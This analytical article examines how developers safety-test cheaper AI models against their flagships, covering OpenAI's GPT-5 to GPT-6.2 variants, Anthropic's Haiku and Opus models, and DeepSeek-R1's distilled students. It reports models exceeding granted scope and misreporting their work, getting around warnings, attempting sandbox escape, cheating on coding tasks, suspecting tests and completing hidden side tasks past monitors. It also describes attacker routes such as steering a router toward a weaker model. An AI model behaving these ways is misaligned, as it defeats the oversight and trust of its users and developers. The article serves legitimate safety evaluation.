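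Outside testers focused on gpt-5-thinking. More than 400 testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs reported results for gpt-5-thinking but not for its smaller versions.

OpenAI also used some results from one model for another in the same family. Thinking-pro is the thinking model with extra computation running in parallel, and OpenAI considered the thinking model's content-safety results "strong proxies" for thinking-pro's. But it ran its biology tests on thinking-pro directly, because the extra computation can raise scores and the thinking model was already close to the High threshold. Google's safety buffer for its Flash models is based on the same reasoning.

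### Facts, health and hacking

The small models behaved very differently from the large ones on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. OpenAI reports the shares of correct and wrong answers, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
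| thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Thinking-mini gave fewer wrong answers than thinking because it declined to answer half the questions, an improvement on o4-mini, which almost always guessed. But when they did answer, thinking-mini was wrong more often than thinking, and thinking-nano was wrong about three times in four. The models had no web access in this test, so the gap is probably smaller in ChatGPT, which can search.

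Thinking and thinking-mini were much closer on health. On the hard part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they scored 46.2% and 40.3%. Main scored 25.5%, so a person with a difficult medical question would probably get a better answer from the small reasoning model than from the large fast one.

Thinking-mini even beat thinking in OpenAI's cyber range tests, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network to reach a set goal. OpenAI used five scenarios, with 30 attempts at each. Without help, thinking solved none, while thinking-mini solved one of the easier scenarios twice. When OpenAI supplied a rough plan, thinking solved two scenarios and thinking-mini solved four, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

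The unaided result is weak evidence on its own. A model that succeeds once in 15 attempts, as thinking-mini did, would fail 30 times in a row about 13% of the time. The results with a plan are more convincing. OpenAI thought the difference was probably because thinking usually made shorter attempts than thinking-mini, so it may have more to do with persistence than skill.

OpenAI concluded that no GPT-5 model reached High in cybersecurity, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's need for hints supports that. But testing only gpt-5-thinking would have missed the family's best result on the cyber range. Google's argument that a generally weaker model must be weaker at each dangerous skill would have been wrong here, although its conclusion about the High threshold would have been right.

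### Which models got the biology safeguards

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the thinking model as High in the biological and chemical area. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but thought it was close to being able to.

OpenAI extended the safeguards to thinking-mini. It trained both models to refuse help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions for research that could be used for either medicine or an attack. A fast classifier flags conversations with either model about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether each answer is safe to show. OpenAI also scans accounts for misuse and can ban users.

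Thinking-mini was no easier to misuse than the larger thinking model on two sets of difficult prompts. When biologists tried to get dangerous information, thinking-mini gave a safe answer 93.6% of the time and the larger model 92.1%, before either automated check was applied. Thinking-mini also did slightly better on prompts resembling real use.

OpenAI's description of these safeguards doesn't mention thinking-nano. The omission is probably defensible, since a model that knows so little is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon. But factual recall is only a rough measure of laboratory skill, and OpenAI discusses no biology results for nano that would settle the question.

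### One product, several models

In ChatGPT, a router chose between GPT-5's main and thinking models according to the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, the mini version of each model took over. One person could therefore use four models with different safety results.

The difference between main and thinking was large on jailbreaks. With prompts about non-violent crime, main gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time and thinking 0.5%. If a share s of such prompts goes to the weaker model, the product's overall failure rate is

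(1 − s) · f₁ + s · f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the failure rates of the stronger and weaker models. With an even split between thinking and main, the rate is about 3.6%.

That average applies to people who don't try to influence the router. An attacker can word a request so that it looks simple and goes to main, or use up the limit with harmless questions to reach a mini model. The product is therefore only as safe against an attacker as its weakest model, which is a good reason to publish full results for every model.

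Separate scores also don't show what happens when a conversation switches from one model to another. The second model has to continue from the first model's answers, and an attacker might get the first to agree to something the second would have refused. OpenAI said in the report that it planned to combine the models into one.

### GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI's Instant models answer quickly, with little reasoning. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate report for one of them, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and the biological and chemical area.

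OpenAI based the cyber rating on tests at a much higher reasoning setting than customers would get. At that setting, Instant did about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High. On the cyber range, which now has 13 scenarios, Instant solved ten, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved nine and GPT-5.5 Thinking solved twelve. Instant also scored between those two models on two other hacking tests.

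GPT-5.5 Thinking needed safeguards, and the weaker Instant wasn't exempt because testing showed that it probably still reached High. Some users may face unnecessary restrictions as a result, since Instant at its normal setting is presumably less capable than the version OpenAI tested.

The scenario counts are less precise than they look. Instant failed a basic exercise in controlling a remote machine but passed an expanded version of the same exercise. A single success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, so a model's count can easily rise or fall by one through luck.

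OpenAI gave less explanation for the High biological rating, which looks like a precaution because the test results were mixed. Instant beat the median expert on virology questions. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, it passed the experts' consensus score of 80% only if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. On a test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, it scored below the expert baseline and the models OpenAI compared it with.

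For AI self-improvement, OpenAI did rely on the larger model. It ran no tests in this area because Instant performed worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general evaluations. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI says "evaluations of final checkpoints" showed that Instant had no plausible chance of reaching High. OpenAI may mean those general evaluations, but it doesn't explain the apparent contradiction.

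The content-safety results show another weakness that tests of GPT-5.5 Thinking could not have revealed. The table gives the share of safe answers on deliberately difficult prompts, measured without the filters OpenAI puts around the model.

| Type of request | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 90.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 95.7% |
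| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |

OpenAI reported statistically significant declines from GPT-5.3 Instant only for gore and sexual content. It added a filter against graphic erotic material and further protections for users it believes are under 18.

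The row on minors shows that comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. The score fell with every version, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 7.6% to 19.0% over the series, but the drop from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 was too small to be statistically significant. A comparison with the oldest model in the table would have made the decline much easier to notice.

Instant also did worse than its predecessor on jailbreaks, although OpenAI called those results directional because it was still changing the test. The model's own refusals also got worse on artificial prompts about biological weapons, so OpenAI repeated that test with its automated monitors switched on. The model and monitors together did significantly better. This is the right way to test the product customers use, but the result also means that much of the protection depends on the monitors.

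### Terra and Luna in the GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three models on 26 June: Sol (the flagship), Terra (mid-priced) and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI said that Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

The three share a system card, and OpenAI treats all of them, from the flagship to the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity and in the biological and chemical area. Because the flagship is High, the framework's exemption for distilled models doesn't apply in those two areas. None of the three reached High for AI self-improvement. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had left thinking-nano out of its account of biology safeguards.

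Although the models share a rating, OpenAI adapted the safeguards to what each model could do. Lighter safeguards for Luna could be reasonable if Luna is less capable, but OpenAI would need Luna's own test results to justify them.

According to an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measures content safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use something close to it, and dangerous capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. This division is sensible, and it avoids testing a fast model only in its least capable form, which would be an easy mistake to make.

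Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less impressed with the original card. In *GPT-5.6*, he called it a light read by his standards and wrote that it lacked many things that reports from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic include. He did think it gave a consistent picture of Sol as a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 that still fell short of Anthropic's Mythos.

### GPT-6 Sol and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

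Sol was the flagship until GPT-6, when OpenAI put Astra above it. Franzen reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September as models for common work that needs less intelligence. On 7 October, OpenAI published a separate safety update for the two models, with chapters on refusals, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment.

By then OpenAI had already released a stronger version of Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol. It launched the model on 29 September, a day after news broke that it had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on AFP, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short because it did not reliably stay within the scope and authority it had been given and did not properly report its work to users.

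OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's prices. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) calls it the first 6.1-series model to debut publicly.

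GPT-6.1 Sol shares a version number with the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. If both came from the same training methods, GPT-6.1 Sol might have the same faults. It is described as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, the product it replaces, but that doesn't establish how much of its training it shares with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The alignment results are more informative. The first two rows below come from Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, and the third from OpenAI's statement in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*.

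| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer | None | None | None |

OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary work. They do suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol didn't simply share the problem of the larger GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse at staying within limits set by users. GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at this than the model it replaced. Hindustan Times also quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Sol was more open about broken search tools and better at respecting explicit restrictions.

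However, GPT-6 Sol had set a low standard for GPT-6.1 Sol to beat. GPT-6 Sol tried to get around warnings almost four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed the computer-use test about seven times as often. Astra's results would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Sol's behavior, even though OpenAI had trained the two models with similar methods and released them within three weeks of each other.

GPT-6 Astra is also a questionable baseline. Thanh Niên reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it straying from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Comparing GPT-6.1 Sol directly with GPT-6.1 Astra would be more useful, because it would show how far Sol was from the behaviour that OpenAI considered unfit for release and whether the company held both models to the same standard.

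Releasing the smaller model can still be reasonable when the larger one fails. A flagship that can work longer on a complicated task has more chances to exceed its instructions, and a separately trained model may have learned better habits. But the developer must then justify the release entirely with the small model's own test results, because the flagship's results are evidence against it.

GPT-6.1 Sol's capabilities are close to GPT-6 Astra's, which weakens any claim that its smaller size makes it safer for cybersecurity. Digital Trends reports that it matched Astra on DeepSWE, which tests long software projects, and came within 2.1 points on a test of operating a computer. Astra kept a clearer lead on scientific tasks, where it scored 68.1%, but it cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

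In October, OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical in cybersecurity, the same rating it had given Astra earlier that month. It still recommended GPT-6.1 Sol over Terra for the most complex coding. Coding and hacking are different skills, so Sol could in principle be less dangerous than Terra, but OpenAI would need results from hacking tests of Sol itself to justify rating it below Critical.

OpenAI first released the model to paying users in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming, and to developers through the API. It was not yet available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which kept it away from most casual users. This limit did little to reduce the alignment risk, because a model is most likely to exceed its authority when it works as an agent on computers and code.

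### Terra's addendum and the GPT-6.2 report

OpenAI had not released a GPT-6.1 flagship, so it published its report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra report. For the addendum, dated 26 October, OpenAI repeated several of Astra's alignment tests on Terra. One test gives the model a very hard hacking problem and a honeypot, which is a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and checks whether the model takes the shortcut. GPT-6 Sol's results show why these tests are worth repeating for each model.

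OpenAI returned to a shared report for its next release. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers both Astra and Sol. It has a chapter on OpenAI's internal use of the two models and sections on the tests for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity. A shared report makes it easy to compare a cheaper model with its flagship, as long as OpenAI gives results for both on the same tests.

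Much of a small model's safety report will be dull, but the routine results still need to be included in case something goes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, made this point about that report, even though he skipped many results that looked exactly as expected. The steady decline in the Instant models' handling of sexual content involving minors is visible only because OpenAI kept publishing the scores.

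## Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5: separate reports for cheaper models

Anthropic gave its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 its own system card in October 2025, and a year later it did the same for each member of the Claude 5.5 family. Anthropic's main model sizes are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, and by mid-2026 it also sold a more expensive model, Fable. Anthropic had covered its previous small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in an October 2024 addendum to the Claude 3 model card, together with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

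Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 is 39 pages long. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, the software developer Willison (2025) noted that the model cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a third of the price of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's benchmarks, it performed close to Sonnet 4, which had been a leading model five months earlier.

Anthropic describes Haiku 4.5 in its system card as "not a frontier model". OpenAI had said the same of GPT-4.1 to explain why it published no system card. Anthropic still published one, but ran fewer tests.

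### Ruling out the higher safety level

According to the card, the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required Anthropic to test a model to decide which AI Safety Level (ASL) applied to it. Each level is a set of safeguards and security measures, stricter than the one below. Anthropic applied the testing requirement to Haiku 4.5 although it also sold stronger models.

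Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had ASL-3 safeguards. In biology, ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic ran what it calls rule-out tests, which check that a model doesn't need ASL-3 safeguards.

All of these tests were automated. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions and ran no uplift trials, which test whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help. It tested several versions of Haiku 4.5, including some that almost never refused, and reported results for the version that scored highest on most tests.

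| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocol questions (ProtocolQA) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Virology questions (VCT) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-order screening, third criterion | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Hard software problems (ASL-3 checkpoint: 50%) | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

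Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower on three of the five biology tests, so Anthropic decided that ASL-2 was enough. Google had also relied on a related model when it released its Flash models, but Anthropic ran the same tests on Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and published the scores, so readers can see where Haiku 4.5 scored higher.

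Haiku 4.5's abilities were uneven on the two long virology tasks. Each task has a sequence design part and a protocol design part, and the overall score is close to the product of the two. Haiku 4.5 scored about 0.87 on sequence design and 0.88 on protocol design in the first task, and about 0.19 and 0.87 in the second. Anthropic reasonably took the 0.19 as a sign that the model was not reliably good at sequence design. But its protocol scores were slightly above Sonnet 4's on both tasks. On one criterion of the screening test it scored 0.5, higher than the 0.42 of Sonnet 4.5, a model with ASL-3 safeguards.

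Anthropic also ran its harder ASL-4 biology tests as a precaution, and Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* claims limited risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the card has results only for biology.

Haiku 4.5 would have needed ASL-3 safeguards if Anthropic had carried over Sonnet 4.5's safety level. Testing the small model separately let Anthropic sell it with lighter safeguards, which probably cost less to run and block fewer harmless requests. A separate assessment can therefore benefit the developer as well as reveal new risks.

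It also gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly, because a low score saves money. Reporting the highest-scoring version partly addresses this concern. The lack of human experts is harder to defend, since a skilled person can sometimes draw out capabilities that an automated test misses.

### Refusals, prompt injection and alignment

Anthropic ran a much fuller set of behaviour tests. All figures in the table are percentages.

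| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to forbidden requests | 99.38 | 99.29 | 99.72 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.26 |
| Malicious coding requests refused, with final safeguards | 99.17 | 95.51 | 79.92 |
| Prompt injections stopped in computer use, no added safeguards | 72.2 | 78.0 | Not supported |
| Prompt injections stopped in computer use, with safeguards | 92.4 | 82.6 | Not supported |
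| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 6 | 1 | 60 |
| Correct answers on a bias test when the context is clear | 71.2 | 82.2 | 76.7 |

Haiku 3.5 refused forbidden requests slightly more often than Haiku 4.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Haiku 3.5 also refused many harmless questions, such as one from parents about warning signs of radicalization. Haiku 4.5 answered those, but it also occasionally gave high-level information about biological and radiological weapons where the older model had refused. Anthropic judged the information too vague to be harmful and said it was working on the problem.

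Sonnet 4.5's results would have predicted most of Haiku 4.5's fairly well, but Haiku 4.5 cheated more often on the coding tasks and was less accurate on the bias test, where it also did worse than its own predecessor.

Anthropic tested alignment by having Sonnet 4.5 invent users, tools and situations to draw out bad behaviour over 830 conversations. Haiku 4.5 showed less misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, and in the launch post Anthropic called it "our safest model yet" by this measure. But in the system card, Anthropic wrote that it could not confidently rank Haiku 4.5 above Sonnet 4.5, because Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 9% of the conversations, more than three times Opus 4.1's rate.

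Anthropic had examined Sonnet 4.5's internal workings, but it reserved that work for frontier models and did not investigate Haiku 4.5 further in this way. It cited Sonnet 4.5's encouraging results as one reason not to worry about Haiku 4.5. So even this separate report relies partly on another model's assessment, on the point where the direct evidence about Haiku 4.5 was weakest. Anthropic also skipped pre-release testing by its government partners because Haiku 4.5 was not a frontier model.

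### Weaker models under version 3 of the policy

By 2026 Anthropic was using version 3 of its policy and two new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, a danger close to the one ASL-3 addressed in biology. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for some of its safeguards.

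Under this version, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, each covering several models. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". It covers all other models in a single section of about a page.

To apply the policy to a model that isn't its most capable, Anthropic tests the model, compares it with a stronger one, and extends the stronger model's conclusions to it if it finds nothing new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 takes this approach to alignment, with Fable 5 as the stronger model. The tests still matter because a model can be riskier than its predecessor without being the company's strongest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnets.

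At least one of Anthropic's commitments applies only to frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which had described this earlier commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The original wording was "all future frontier models". A cheap model could be more capable than Opus 4.5 and still not be covered if Anthropic didn't consider it a frontier model.

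### What Opus 5.5's card tests directly

Claude Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Anthropic's top model, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. It costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Opus 5, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*.

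Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 combines new tests with conclusions about earlier models, including Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. The table also draws on Anthropic's (2026) online summaries of its system cards.

| Subject | Tested on Opus 5.5 | Taken from earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Ability compared with earlier models | The cautious decision to treat such models as CB-1 |
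| New chemical and biological weapons | Automated tests and expert red-teaming | The weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 |
| AI research | Internal engineering problems and outside tests | The comparison with Mythos 5.1 |
| Misalignment | Behavioural audit, attempts to leave a sandbox, hidden tasks | The overall rating of "low" from the August Risk Report |
| Cyberattacks | All the cyber tests in the card | The rules that Opus 5's safeguards enforce |

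Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, so Anthropic could not argue that it was safe because it was weaker. The experts found that the model still struggled to come up with original ideas for new weapons, sometimes relied on the abstracts of scientific papers, and made errors that a non-specialist would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2 and gave it Fable 5.1's expanded biology safeguards.

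The misalignment rating depends more on earlier work. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low, after incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain how its models would behave. It then judged that Opus 5.5 did not add to that risk. The new tests give this judgment some support. In scenarios that tempted the model to leave its sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), it tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, and all the attempts were of low severity.

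Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on AI research problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Anyone relying on Fable 5.1's results would have missed a weakness in Opus 5.5's refusals. As a coding agent without extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 also handled long conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 did.

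### Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic used an argument much like Google's for Sonnet 5.5. It found Sonnet 5.5 weaker than Opus 5.5 on most tests and concluded that it was also below the higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy. The overall gap was small, with Sonnet 5.5 scoring 167.93 on Anthropic's capability index and Opus 5.5 scoring 169.12. But Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 on new weapons, and used that estimate to justify lighter biology safeguards.

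Haiku 5.5 followed on 7 October 2026 with its own system card. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*).

Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so within a year its smallest model went from not needing safeguards against this danger to needing them. Anthropic again used only automated tests for known weapons. That is easier to accept than it was for Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, so if the tests overstated the model's ability, the result is some unnecessary refusals.

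The conclusion that Haiku 5.5 is below CB-2 depends on the model being weaker than Opus 5 and other models that Anthropic had already placed below that threshold. The gap is large enough that the conclusion seems safe. Haiku 5.5 did beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

Anthropic tested whether Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without being caught, rather than assuming that a weaker model must be better aligned. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test when the monitor could not see its reasoning, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try.

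Claude Haiku 5.5's cyber safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but looser than those on other recent Claude models, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. The safeguards allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing.

The new tests also made Haiku 4.5 look more vulnerable than it had in 2025. The model's 2025 card reported some of the best scores against prompt injection among 25 model variants. On a benchmark Anthropic used in 2026, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. The tests differ, so the 2025 result wasn't necessarily wrong, but customers who still relied on it a year later would have trusted the model too much.

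### Length and independent checks

Anthropic's reports on its larger models have become very long. The blog post *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) says the Opus 4.8 card is 244 pages long and argues that evaluation is falling behind capability. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops", but after reading two of them he found OpenAI's shorter card "stingy".

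The length of a safety report doesn't show how independent it is. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, but only for its effect on AI research, using five tasks and ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess its alignment, so Anthropic still largely made those judgments itself.

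Mowshowitz had already criticised that reliance on internal judgment in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process for reaching such decisions was breaking down. He also wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was weaker at cyberattacks and biology partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. If so, a developer can deliberately make a cheaper model less dangerous, and only tests of that model can show whether the attempt worked.

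Mowshowitz's most specific complaint, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, concerns the threshold for new weapons. He pointed out that version 3.3 of the policy counts a model as dangerous only if it can stand in for scarce human experts, whereas the earlier wording covered significant help in general. The new threshold is harder to reach, and he objected to Anthropic calling the change a clarification in its card. Anthropic later placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model's weaknesses kept it from substituting for such experts. It then used that conclusion for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so any mistake in setting the threshold for Opus 5.5 would also affect both cheaper models.

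## The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models: what carries over from teacher to student

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say little about how they make their cheaper models, so outsiders can't check how much a small variant takes from its flagship. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models distilled from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It published their weights and described how it trained them, so other researchers could compare the students with their teacher and with the models they were built from.

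### How DeepSeek trained the students

R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the students have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. DeepSeek built four of them from Qwen models and two from Llama models, all openly available. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. DeepSeek collected problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, and had an unfinished version of R1 write several solutions to each, with the reasoning included.
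2. It kept the solutions that were correct and readable, about 600,000 in all.
3. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, partly reused from the training data of its earlier model DeepSeek-V3.
4. It trained each small model to reproduce these texts, going through the whole set two or three times.

DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the students after distillation. It expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially, but wanted to show what distillation could do alone.

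Each student therefore got its starting weights from one model and most of its examples from another, R1. In principle, either model could pass on a tendency to refuse harmful requests. However, DeepSeek started five of the six students from base models, which can predict text but have not had the safety training of a finished chatbot. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

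The examples probably taught the students little about refusing. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples before R1's last stage of training, which rewarded harmless answers. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of all the examples. General tasks, where any refusals would probably appear, make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the text, because the answers are short.

### Capability

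The students' test scores show that R1's reasoning ability carried over well.

| Model | Starting model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
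| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1, the teacher | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student model solved three times as many contest mathematics problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science and coding. Nearly half the training examples were mathematical, and only about 1% were in the category that covers science.

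DeepSeek also trained the 32B student's starting model without any examples from R1, using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model solved 47.0% of the mathematics problems, against 72.6% for the distilled one, which shows how much the teacher contributed.

All six students scored below R1 on every benchmark DeepSeek reported for them. This lends some support to Google's use of Pro test results for its Flash models. But DeepSeek didn't follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which could still push a student past its teacher in one field. The benchmarks also don't include tests for severe risks.

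A developer should therefore presume that a student has gained some of its teacher's dangerous abilities, at least where the training examples cover related skills. It is riskier to assume that the student is no more capable than its teacher. That is a reasonable guess if the student has had no further training and the starting model wasn't already better than the teacher at the skill in question.

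### A safety report for the teacher only

In March 2025, two months after the release, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* that nobody had yet comprehensively evaluated the safety of the distilled models. DeepSeek later included a long safety report in the expanded, peer-reviewed version of its paper, but that report has no results for the distilled models. Some of its results date from April 2025, so it can't have accompanied the January release.

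In its report on R1, DeepSeek is fairly frank about the model's unsafe answers. It wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and had GPT-4o judge the answers. R1 answered 25.2% of the questions unsafely, slightly more than GPT-4o did, and 85.9% when DeepSeek added jailbreaks. DeepSeek's online service has a filter that picks out suspicious conversations by keyword and has DeepSeek-V3 review them. With the filter on, the rates fell to 8.5% without jailbreaks and 4.3% with them.

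The filtered results don't apply to someone who downloads a student and runs it without a filter. DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar filter, but it can't make them. The unfiltered results are not much more useful, because the tested model went through a stage of safety training after it had produced most of the students' training examples.

The distilled models share R1's name, which adds to the confusion. Arrieta and colleagues compared o3-mini with a model they called "DeepSeek-R1", but it was the 70B student built from Llama, so their results are evidence about that student, not about R1.

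### Safety before and after distillation

The 70B student is the best test of whether distillation weakens refusals, because it started as a model that already had safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the student with R1 and with that original model in English. Zhang and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom made the same comparison in Chinese. In the table, a higher figure always means a safer result. R1's Chinese scores are calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues published with and without R1.

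| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, the starting model | 70B student | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| English: requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| English: requests to run harmful code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| English: requests to carry out phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese: recognizing risky content | 87.4% | 82.6% | 71.4% |
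| Chinese: refusing risky questions | 52.5% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Chinese: avoiding harmful answers | 93.1% | 96.5% | 99.3% |

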